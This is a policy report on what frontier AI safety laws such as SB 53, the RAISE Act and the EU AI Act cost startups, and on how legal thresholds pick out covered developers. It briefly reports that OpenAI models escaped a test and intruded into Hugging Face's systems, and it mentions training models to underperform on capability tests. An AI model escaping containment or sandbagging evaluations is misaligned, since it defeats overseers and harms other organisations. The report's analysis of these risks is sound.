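Evaluators, secure computers and weeks of waiting all cost money, and an expense that one company can easily afford can ruin another. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $2 million a year. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.04% of it on compliance, while a company with $10 million would spend 20%, which could easily be more than its profit.

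Startup investors often make this argument against safety rules, and the arithmetic is correct. But the argument matters for frontier AI only if most of the cost is fixed and companies with $10 million in revenue pay it, directly or through their suppliers.

### The parts of the bill

| Cost | What makes it grow | Effect on a small frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a safety framework | Very little; the list of dangers is much the same for everyone | Large relative to revenue, but mostly in the first year |
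| Legal advice | The number of laws and how vague they are | Large relative to revenue |
| Reporting | The number of models and incidents | Small unless something goes wrong |
| Testing | The model's abilities and how often the company releases one | Moderate, because weaker models need fewer tests |
| Security | How much a thief would want the model, and how many people and computers handle it | Potentially very large |
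| Delay | The sales a model would have made, or the cash a company spends while it waits | Depends on how much cash it has |

Frameworks, reports and legal advice mostly take up staff time. Security can cost far more. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

Delay may be the largest cost, and it is the hardest to estimate. Suppose a large developer's new model would bring in $1 billion in sales, spread evenly over its first year. A 45-day wait, the period in Senator Warner's September bill, would postpone about $123 million of those sales. A small developer with no product yet would lose no sales, but it would still pay for staff and computers. If it had $100 million in the bank and spent $10 million a month, it would spend 15% of its cash during the wait. Such a wait is only a proposal for now, and California's SB 53 does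 not require one.

### Estimates and the people who made them

The most detailed cost estimate for large models comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules. It estimates the cost of complying with the version of the European Union's AI Act that the European Parliament was then proposing. It assumes that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months, at San Francisco salaries, and would fail its first outside evaluation and need a second.

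| | Model trained with 10^24 operations | Model trained with 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Total investment | €61 million | €1,993 million |
| Internal tests | €362,500 | €644,000 |
| Outside tests | €101,000 | €410,000 |
| Documents and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The Future Society called these costs negligible, and they are small compared with the cost of building a model. But the figures support part of the startup investors' argument. The larger model uses 100 times as much computing as the smaller one and needs 33 times the investment, yet compliance costs only 1.7 times as much. Most of the compliance cost is therefore fixed, and it takes up 19 times as large a share of the smaller developer's budget as of the larger developer's. Even so, a company that can spend €61 million on building a model can probably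 afford another €824,000 for compliance.

A critic of regulation arrived at a similar amount. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several leading language models to read the state's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $400 an hour, the first year would cost between $0.4 million and $1.1 million. Asking chatbots is a weak method, but Rinehart works at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, and opposed the bill, so he had no reason to want a low number. The version he assessed also required outside audits, which the legislature later removed.

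The US government made its own estimate for a narrower rule, which would have required the largest developers to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) explains that officials expected the reporting to take 5,000 hours a year in total, across no more than 15 companies. That is 333 hours each if all 15 reported, or 1,000 if only five did. Three trade associations, whose members would have had to do the work, said the total was far too low.

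Official estimates of this kind have a poor record. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by Congress's auditors, who found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

The Future Society and Rinehart are in opposing camps, but both give estimates of roughly $1 million, which is still fairly reassuring about the cost of paperwork and routine tests. Neither priced much stronger security or a long wait, so we can infer little from their estimates about the cost of frontier rules that require either.

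Laws that regulate how companies use AI can cost an ordinary startup much more. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system, or make up as much as 17% of a system's total cost. AB 1018, a 2025 California bill, would have covered automated decisions that seriously affect people. In *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, Rinehart (2025) again used language models and estimated that the bill would cost each company $2 million to $6 million over ten years. For a company with $10 million in annual revenue, that is 2% to 6% of revenue. The state's water board warned that the bill might cover even Excel workbooks. Founders' complaints about the cost of AI regulation may therefore be justified for bills like AB 1018 but not for SB 53.

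### How costs reach startups with no duties

Most startups have no duties under the frontier laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's amended law does not treat a company as a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts or builds on other companies' models. Such a company can still face indirect costs.

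Safety obligations on model suppliers would most obviously affect startups through higher prices, but paperwork would hardly raise those prices. Suppose a startup with $10 million in revenue spends $4 million of it on a supplier's models. If the supplier has $5 billion in revenue and passes on a $2 million compliance bill in full, its prices rise by 0.04%, and the startup pays an extra $1,600 a year. A safeguard that runs every time someone uses the model could raise prices much more. If it raised them by 20%, the startup would pay an extra $800,000 a year. Competition from open-weight models would limit how much of the safeguard's cost a supplier could pass on.

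Developers can also pass duties down through their contracts. A developer that has 72 hours to report a safety incident may require its customers to report problems within 24 hours. A ten-person company would then need somebody on call at weekends. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) noted that SB 53 mainly targeted large developers, but also flagged businesses that use AI for underwriting, credit decisions and fraud prevention.

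Giving only some customers access changes competition between them more than delaying access for everyone equally, which has little effect. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, so a security startup outside that group would have to compete using weaker tools, and might also have to compete against OpenAI, its supplier. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) point out in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* the irony that OpenAI and Anthropic could profit from selling cyber-defence tools. The restriction may still be right, since the same features would help criminals, but the company that decides who gets access shouldn't also be free to favour its own product.

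Startups that modify open-weight models depend on developers continuing to release them. A rule requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model would end such releases, because developers can't switch off weights that other people have downloaded. Early drafts of California's SB 1047 raised this fear. Legislators limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control before passing the bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. CSIS found no shutdown requirement in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan, so current state laws don't threaten open releases in this way.

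Differences between state laws add some legal work. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. California limits fines to $1 million per violation, while New York allows $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois also requires outside evaluation. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal law should replace this patchwork of state laws because similar patchworks for other digital technologies proved costly and confusing.

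Differing state laws seem manageable for frontier developers, who can write one framework and meet the shortest deadline everywhere. This costs roughly as much as complying with the strictest law. New York has also moved closer to California's approach and postponed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Londono's argument is stronger for laws on hiring or lending software, which a startup may have to satisfy separately in each state where it has customers.

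Investors might also avoid startups that could one day face expensive rules. Nobody has measured this effect for the frontier laws, and the closest evidence comes from privacy law.

### What happened after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It limited what companies could do with personal data and allowed fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compares the change in venture deals in the EU under the GDPR with the change in the United States over the same months. European technology companies got 17.6% fewer deals per week than expected from the American trend, and the average deal was 39.6% smaller, with the largest effects on young companies.

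These effects are large, but the study covered only about four months after the law took effect. Some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would enforce it. American investment may also have grown for unrelated reasons, and this method would count that growth as a European loss.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that about a third of available apps left the store because of GDPR, the EU's privacy law, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users, so the loss of new apps probably mattered more. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will become popular, so fewer launches mean fewer successes. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that the law reduced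 the long-run benefit to app users by about a third, not counting any gain in privacy.

That study had more data and covered a longer period than the venture study, but it lacked a good comparison group because almost any app could have European users. Its estimate relies heavily on changes over time, so another change in the app store around May 2018 could account for part of the estimated effect.

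Both studies are good reasons to worry about a rule that covers nearly every company, but they are a poor guide to one that covers a handful. The GDPR applied to someone who made a free game at home and collected players' email addresses, whereas SB 53 imposes no obligations on them. California's economists thought the state's new privacy rules might apply to as many as 52,326 businesses, while the Commerce Department expected its reporting rule for frontier AI to apply to 15 at most.

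The GDPR also restricted personal data that many small companies relied on for advertising revenue, whereas requiring OpenAI to test its models does not take away any startup's source of income. The studies would be more relevant if legislators lowered the frontier laws' thresholds far enough to cover ordinary startups, or if investors expected them to do so.

### AI funding under the new laws

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and has not caused an obvious collapse in investment. Crunchbase, which tracks startups, counted more than $200 billion of funding for AI companies in 2025, roughly half of all venture investment. In a single week in September 2026, Dotan and colleagues reported that the French developer Mistral and the coding company Cognition had each raised billions.

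This is weak evidence that the law is harmless, because a few enormous deals can hide a fall in the number of small ones, and so can a boom if the loss is only several percent. Researchers will also struggle to measure SB 53's effect by comparing companies in different places, as Jia, Jin and Wagman did for the GDPR. New York's law applies to developers that make their models available in the state, wherever they are based, so a developer in Texas is not a useful comparison. Too few companies are close to the thresholds for statistics to help much. Interviews with founders and investors who considered training a frontier model and decided against it might be more informative than funding totals.

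### What startups can gain

Rules for large developers can also help small companies, most directly by preventing accidents that reach them. When OpenAI's models escaped their test in July, Hugging Face, a much smaller company with no say in how OpenAI isolated its tests, had to detect and stop the intrusion and investigate the damage. Dotan and colleagues found that startups worried more about cybersecurity than about AI threatening humanity, so protection from such accidents is close to what they say they want. But only a rule that improved security would provide it, and publishing a safety framework would not have kept OpenAI's models out of Hugging Face's systems.

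A predictable procedure can also cost startups less than an unpredictable one. The government's export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days in June. A startup with $10 million in annual revenue that could sell nothing without Anthropic's Fable 5 would have lost about $490,000 of sales in that time, about 300 times the $1,600 it might have paid for its supplier's paperwork. A law with published standards, notice and a right of appeal might have prevented most of that loss, but a regulator with the power to block models could also cause such interruptions more often.

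It is plausible that safety obligations on frontier developers help startups win customers' trust, but there is less evidence for this. A hospital that buys software from a startup may want to know whether the OpenAI model it runs on is safe, and the startup can't inspect OpenAI to find out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) suggests that assessments of published frameworks can help companies that build on a model understand the operational and legal risks they might inherit. Because frameworks show only what a developer plans to do, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends outside reviews of whether companies follow them, and lists customers and downstream developers among those who would benefit. Neither paper measures whether these assessments or reviews help startups win more customers.

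In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Alex Bores, who co-wrote the act, argues that minimum standards in New York removed the competitive pressure to cut corners on cybersecurity and would do the same for frontier AI. A new frontier developer would benefit too, since it could meet the standard without being undercut by a less careful rival.

Some free-market analysts accept part of this argument. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules.

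### Who benefits from the rules

Accusations of regulatory capture are hard to settle by guessing at motives, because a sincere company and a cynical one might ask Congress for the same law. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), White House adviser David Sacks made that accusation against Amodei's November plan. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that he had already portrayed the alarm about AI in September as a political ploy by the major companies and suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" a researcher's resignation from Anthropic.

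According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks thinks worried companies should slow down without asking for anything in return, and he would rely on product liability instead of government approval. His approach avoids giving incumbents a licence that would protect them. But liability would still favour large companies, because a $50 million judgment that Google could easily pay would put a startup out of business.

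The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that lawmakers should punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate model development, because companies with large legal departments can handle rules that startups can't. The argument is serious and the firm knows many founders, but it also profits when the companies it invests in have fewer obligations.

In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) thinks the calls to slow down may be sincere, but points out that the extra time would also be strategically useful to the leading laboratories. Each obligation is better judged by who would pay for it than by the motives of its supporters.

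| Obligation | Cost to a leading closed developer | Cost to its rivals | Does it favour the leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Very little, because it already has one | Perhaps $1 million | Slightly |
| Admit outside evaluators | Staff time and some risk to secrets | The same, from a smaller budget | Slightly |
| Wait before using a much better model for AI research | High, because others can catch up | Little until they reach the frontier | No |
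| Let the government block a dangerous model | High | High, with less cash to survive the wait | Only if officials treat them unequally |
| Be able to withdraw a released model | Very little | Impossible for an open-weight developer | Strongly |
| Keep chips and model outputs from Chinese developers | Very little | High for Chinese developers and for startups that modify their models | Strongly |

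Amodei's plan contains everything in the table except a framework requirement and the duty to withdraw a model, so Sacks's accusation applies to some parts of the plan much better than others. The measures against China would weaken the companies that supply startups with their best cheap alternative to Anthropic. There may be good security reasons for these measures, but Anthropic would benefit commercially from them.

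The waiting period is strong evidence against the view that Amodei's proposals are meant to favor Anthropic. A company can easily gain from a law that forces its rivals to copy what it already does, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, notes that Amodei touted Anthropic's voluntary adoption of some of his proposals. But he wants a wait several times longer than the 14 days Anthropic has adopted, which would burden his own company more and give slower rivals time to catch up.

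Companies can also capture a law by weakening it, and the state bills fit this pattern better. CSIS found that the bills closest to existing industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed. New York removed mandatory outside evaluation from its bill after fierce opposition, and California dropped a similar requirement. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI commented on nearly all the frameworks CSIS compared. If incumbents mainly wanted high barriers to entry, they should have welcomed expensive audits. The lighter laws probably suited them and spared startups too, but left the public less protected.

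AI companies can also gain influence through the experts they hire. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out SB 53, lists two contributors who later joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and one who joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, which handles incident reports under the act. All three finished their work on the report before moving, and few people understand the subject well enough to write about it. Still, anyone advising on rules for these companies may know that the same companies are the best-paying employers in the field.

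The same test applies to self-regulation, because incumbents write those rules as well. The auditors and board committee that the 2026 Accord calls for cost Google almost nothing extra, but would be absurd for a company with ten employees. No startup has to adopt them now, but they could become mandatory in practice if government buyers, insurers or courts began to treat the accord as the normal standard of care. Startups would then face a rule they never had a chance to comment on, whereas they can object to a statute before the legislature passes it. The concern about regulatory capture therefore applies to private standards too.

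### Political money in 2026

AI companies and investors also spent heavily on that year's elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a count that puts their spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

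Most of the money came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial support from Anthropic. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Amodei personally gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the nonprofit did not spend the money on elections.

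The networks fought hardest over Bores, an author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, using election filings in October, counted a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. Bores lost the Democratic primary, as Leading the Future wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

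Both networks did badly in November. Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either side lost. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate election, the most it spent on any competitive race. She lost after her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

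The federal total leaves out state contests, where super PACs on both sides also spent money, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026). Those races matter because states have passed the only American laws aimed specifically at frontier developers.

Anthropic supported the side that wanted more rules, while OpenAI's president joined the best-known startup investors on the side that wanted fewer, so the donations don't simply show large companies using regulation against small ones. Startups can't rely on either network to represent them. Bores's law places no duties on companies that only build on other people's models, yet investors who claim to speak for those companies spent millions to keep him out of Congress.

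## How rules can be aimed at leading developers

New York's RAISE Act spares most startups because it applies only to companies that train very large models. The test a law uses to select companies largely determines what it costs small firms and how many dangerous models it covers. Legislators and regulators have five main tests and often combine them.

| Test | What it catches | What it misses | How a developer could avoid it |
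|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very large training runs, often before release | Small models that learned from larger ones | Stop just below the line, or leave some computing out of the count |
| Training cost | Expensive models | Dangerous models that cost little | Value its own chips cheaply, or split the cost between projects |
| Company revenue | Established businesses that can afford to comply | Rich laboratories that sell very little | Delay sales, or keep the laboratory outside the larger company's control |
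| Measured capability | Dangerous models of any size | Abilities that the tests fail to reveal | Test less, or train the model to do badly |
| Designation by an authority | Exceptions that fixed lines miss | Models that officials don't know about | Contest the decision, or publish the weights before officials act |

### Counting computation

Most frontier AI laws start with training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that training compute is appealing because it is fairly easy to measure and closely tracks ability among models of the same type. A high compute threshold also automatically exempts small developers, because the biggest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

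The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a common approximation for large language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve that prediction. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, the estimate should include only the parameters it uses.

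A model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The EU presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety or society, and places extra duties on its developer. California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the developer could use five times as much computation and still fall outside the law. A regulator could check the estimate against hardware records. For example, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would take about 53 days to train this model.

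Compute is a less reliable guide to a model's abilities when progress comes from other sources. Caputo (2025) notes that regulators had been able to roughly predict those abilities from the resources that went into pretraining, but that this seemed to be ending. OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, used reinforcement learning to reason before it answered. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that o1 outperformed other leading models in mathematics and coding, and that the much smaller o1-mini beat many of them too.

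Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry estimates that 10% to 20% of training compute now comes after pretraining. If the share were 20% for the model in the example, its total training compute would rise only from 1.8 × 10^25 to 2.25 × 10^25 FLOP, however much its abilities improved. Models like o1 also do better when they have longer to think about each question, and training compute doesn't include the computation used for that thinking.

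Distillation creates a bigger gap. Suppose a developer has the 200-billion-parameter model write a trillion tokens of training text, which takes about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. It then trains a 20-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens, including these, which takes another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the Commission's method, both amounts count towards the small model's total, but the 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the large model does not. The total is therefore 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of the EU threshold, even though the small model may have learned some of the large model's most dangerous skills.

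Better training methods also reduce the computation needed to reach a given ability. If they halved it every year, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in four years, which is below both thresholds. Cheaper chips would let more companies cross a fixed threshold, including some far behind the leaders.

Developers close to a threshold have some freedom in how they count the computing they use. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a developer that honestly reported 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP might have used 1.2 × 10^25. Developers must count the computing used to produce private synthetic data, including discarded samples, but not the computing behind synthetic data that anyone can access. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that companies will exploit such choices and that regulators will respond with burdensome audits that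 don't improve safety.

Compute is therefore a poor measure of danger, but it can still be a useful first filter because developers who train a model with 10^26 FLOP do so deliberately.

### SB 1047, a dispute over aim

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have required developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and it would have let the attorney general sue if a developer's failures led to a catastrophe. It used a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, perhaps the most common criticism of this threshold was that it would come to cover far more than frontier models as computing became cheaper.

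Legislators responded by adding a cost test to SB 1047, under which a model also had to use at least $100 million of computing. Suppose 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million in 2025 and the price then halved every two years. By 2029 the same training run would cost $25 million, and the bill would no longer cover it. This would help startups, but a model doesn't become safer because it is cheaper to train. A cost test can also cause accounting disputes, since a company that owns its chips could claim that using them costs very little. The bill dealt with that by using average cloud prices.

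The bill's rules on modified models also gave startups reason to worry, even though the bill would have placed duties on almost none of them. A startup that fine-tuned a covered model would have taken on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million and passed a separate compute threshold. Below that, the original developer would have remained responsible for modified versions. A startup that spent $200,000 adapting one of Meta's models would have been exempt, but Meta might have stopped publishing weights to avoid being responsible for what thousands of other people did with them.

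Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for almost the opposite reason. CSIS quotes his warning that smaller, specialised models could prove "equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered, and that focusing on the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, which gives some support to his warning about smaller models.

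Critics who defended startups thought the bill would eventually cover too many models, while Newsom thought it missed some dangerous ones. No compute threshold could satisfy both, because one low enough to cover small dangerous models would also cover many more startups.

### The revenue test in SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, did more to address the startups' concerns. A committee of the California State Assembly added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups. Legislators raised it to $500 million in response to opposition, according to a later Assembly analysis. Frontier developers below that threshold have only the law's basic duties.

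A revenue threshold would protect small companies as computing gets cheaper. Even if a company with 20 employees could one day afford 10^26 FLOP, it would avoid the heavier duties until its revenue was large. Revenue is also easy to verify, because companies already have to report it for tax.

SB 53 does much less to address Newsom's objection, because a developer now has to meet two criteria before the main duties apply. CSIS found that an earlier version required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers might pose a substantial catastrophic risk, but legislators removed that requirement. Instead, the state's technology department recommends each year whether to change the definitions, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

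Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models are. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors but sold almost nothing could train one of the world's most capable models and still face only the basic duties. The law also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that passed $500 million in February would not face the heavier duties until the following January.

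A large company can't avoid the revenue test by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary, because the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also counts the revenue of companies under the same control. But it would not normally count the revenue of a minority investor without control, so a laboratory can have a very rich backer and still be small under the law.

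### When a startup becomes responsible for a modified model

Under EU law, a company can create a new model by modifying an existing one, but the law doesn't specify how much modification that takes. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original. For the model in the example, the threshold is 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A startup that trained it further on 20 billion tokens of legal documents would use 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 0.13% of the computing used to train the original. To reach the threshold, it would need five trillion tokens.

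The rule is stricter if the startup doesn't know how much computing the original model took and can't estimate it. The startup then takes on new duties at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk, but at only 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is any other model. Suppose the original has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the systemic-risk threshold. A startup that trains it on another 100 billion tokens uses 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the original figure. It takes on new duties only if it doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it. Requiring developers to publish their training compute would therefore help startups.

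A startup that modifies a model enough to cross the threshold usually has to document only its own changes and the data it used. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the startup must also notify the European Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for its version. The Commission thinks few modifications reach the threshold today, though its guidelines don't bind the courts.

A startup in Europe can even become responsible for a model it hasn't changed. If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU from distribution, and a startup that obtained the model elsewhere builds it into a product for the European market, the Commission treats the startup as the model's provider. A startup that overlooked the exclusion in the licence could have to document how somebody else trained the model, which it may be unable to do.

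California has no one-third rule, and SB 53 rarely applies to startups that only modify a model.

### Do thresholds discourage growth?

French labour law imposes several duties on firms once they reach 50 employees. They must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee, and meet several other requirements. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied how these duties affected innovation, measured by patents, at 182,347 firms between 1994 and 2007.

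The share of firms with patents generally rose with firm size, but it fell sharply just below 50 employees. Because this drop could have had other causes, Aghion and colleagues also looked at about 20,600 manufacturers whose export markets grew or shrank for reasons outside their control. Firms usually patented more when foreign demand rose, but those with 45 to 49 employees responded much less. They seem to have avoided growing because it would have brought new obligations.

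Aghion and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate the total effect. In the model, the rules acted like a tax of about 2.6% on profits and reduced innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual economic growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. They reduced only minor improvements, not the most original inventions. The behaviour of firms just below the threshold is good evidence that the rules discouraged firms from growing, but the 5.7% estimate depends more on the model's assumptions.

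A revenue threshold could discourage AI companies from growing in the same way, but SB 53's $500 million threshold probably has little effect. Suppose a company with $500 million in revenue makes $100 million in profit. If the heavier duties cost it $1 million a year, they take 1% of its profit. A company that expects its revenue to grow from $400 million to $800 million would be unlikely to turn away $300 million of sales to avoid that cost. Very few AI companies are near the threshold anyway, whereas thousands of French firms have almost 50 employees.

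The compute threshold is easier to stay under, because a developer decides when to stop training. Stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP means giving up only about 1% of the training computation, and probably very little ability. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, since the leading developers rarely publish their training compute. Stricter duties would also give companies more reason to stay under both thresholds. A company that would not change its plans to save $1 million might change them to avoid a 45-day wait before every release.

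### Making the threshold less abrupt

Legislators can phase in duties as a company grows, so that no single step costs much. SB 53 does this with two levels. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would add a third level, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). Large developers would publish a safety framework, and only the very largest would have to hire licensed outside verifiers. Adding levels makes each step smaller, but it also creates more thresholds that companies can plan around and more definitions that lawyers can dispute.

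A grace period would give a company time to comply after it first crossed a threshold. The Commission has promised to give particular consideration to companies releasing their first model with systemic risk. A year's grace seems reasonable for hiring an auditor or writing an annual report, but not for protecting model weights, because someone could steal them on the first day. A law could also wait until a company had exceeded the revenue threshold for two years in a row, so that one unusually good year didn't trigger permanent duties.

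A safe harbour treats a company as compliant if it follows an approved standard. The EU's code of practice partly works this way, since developers can use it to show that they meet their obligations. Safe harbours especially help small companies, which can follow a known method instead of paying lawyers to devise one. But leading developers often help write the standards, and a safe harbour that also protected companies from lawsuits would give them little reason to do more than the standard required.

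### How many developers the laws cover

No government has published a full list of the developers its frontier law covers. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. By that count, the California and New York laws, which use the same tests, cover the same two developers. The true number is probably higher, because developers have disclosed too little about many newer models for anyone to estimate their training compute.

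Epoch AI listed about 15 more models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, bringing the total above the EU's threshold to about 18. In August 2026 the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI providers, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). Some of these providers may have no model with systemic risk, so neither figure is a count of leading developers.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months, because the threshold reflects the technology of 2023. The *AI Act* requires the Commission to update it when necessary. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. The Commission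 made a review one of its priorities for 2026 but had not committed to a change by April.

A threshold that covers only the leading developers has to rise as their models improve. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 will not become harmless by 2028 just because better models exist. Raising the threshold makes sense if defences have improved or the models below the new threshold have proved safe, but not just because more companies have crossed the old one.

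### Rules for companies or rules for models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would aim rules at companies instead of models, which would mostly avoid the problem of updating thresholds. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. They estimate that five to ten American companies are building frontier systems. This list changes more slowly than the technology, and no ordinary startup spends close to $1 billion.

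They also argue that many risks depend on how a company operates. A spy might steal a valuable training method, an employee might sabotage a security system, or hundreds of small models working together might do something that none could do alone. They compare frontier AI to banking, where one failure inside a company can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

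The Hugging Face break-in supports their argument, because one of the models involved was for internal research. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they reach the market, which Huxiu's article calls a serious gap. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the act may still apply to some models that a company never releases. Under the Commission's guidelines, for example, the act applies if a company uses a model internally for work essential to a service it provides to others. A rule aimed at OpenAI as a company could require secure testing whether or not a particular model was on the market.

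A spending test also has gaps. It would miss a laboratory that spent $900 million, and a company near the threshold might move some of its research to a partner. It could also miss Chinese developers that build strong models more cheaply. Combining the two approaches seems better than choosing one. SB 53 partly does this, using a model's training compute to identify developers and their revenue to decide how much each must do.

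### A small developer with a dangerous model

Neither approach works well for a company with 15 employees that builds a dangerous model. For example, the developer of the small distilled model described earlier could give it expert knowledge of virology. At 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the model is outside California's law and far below the EU's threshold. Its developer has little revenue and may have spent only a few million dollars.

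A capability test could catch this model, but only if someone runs it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a dangerous result triggers legal duties, developers have a reason not to investigate. A law could weaken that incentive by requiring a few specific tests for every model above a low threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, regardless of what the developer expects to find. The Future Society estimated that outside tests for a model of about that size would cost €101,000. That is a significant expense for a small company, so it might make sense for government testers to do the work for free.

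According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate individual models as having systemic risk if their capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The developer of a model above 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is not among the most capable. This flexibility makes the law less predictable for startups, since officials could decide that a model has systemic risk after its developer has planned around the threshold.

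But designation might not work for the virology model, which is the kind of small, specialised model Newsom had in mind. The EU's duties for general-purpose models don't apply to a model that can do only a narrow range of tasks, however much computing it used. If the model could do little besides virology, the Commission could not designate it under these rules.

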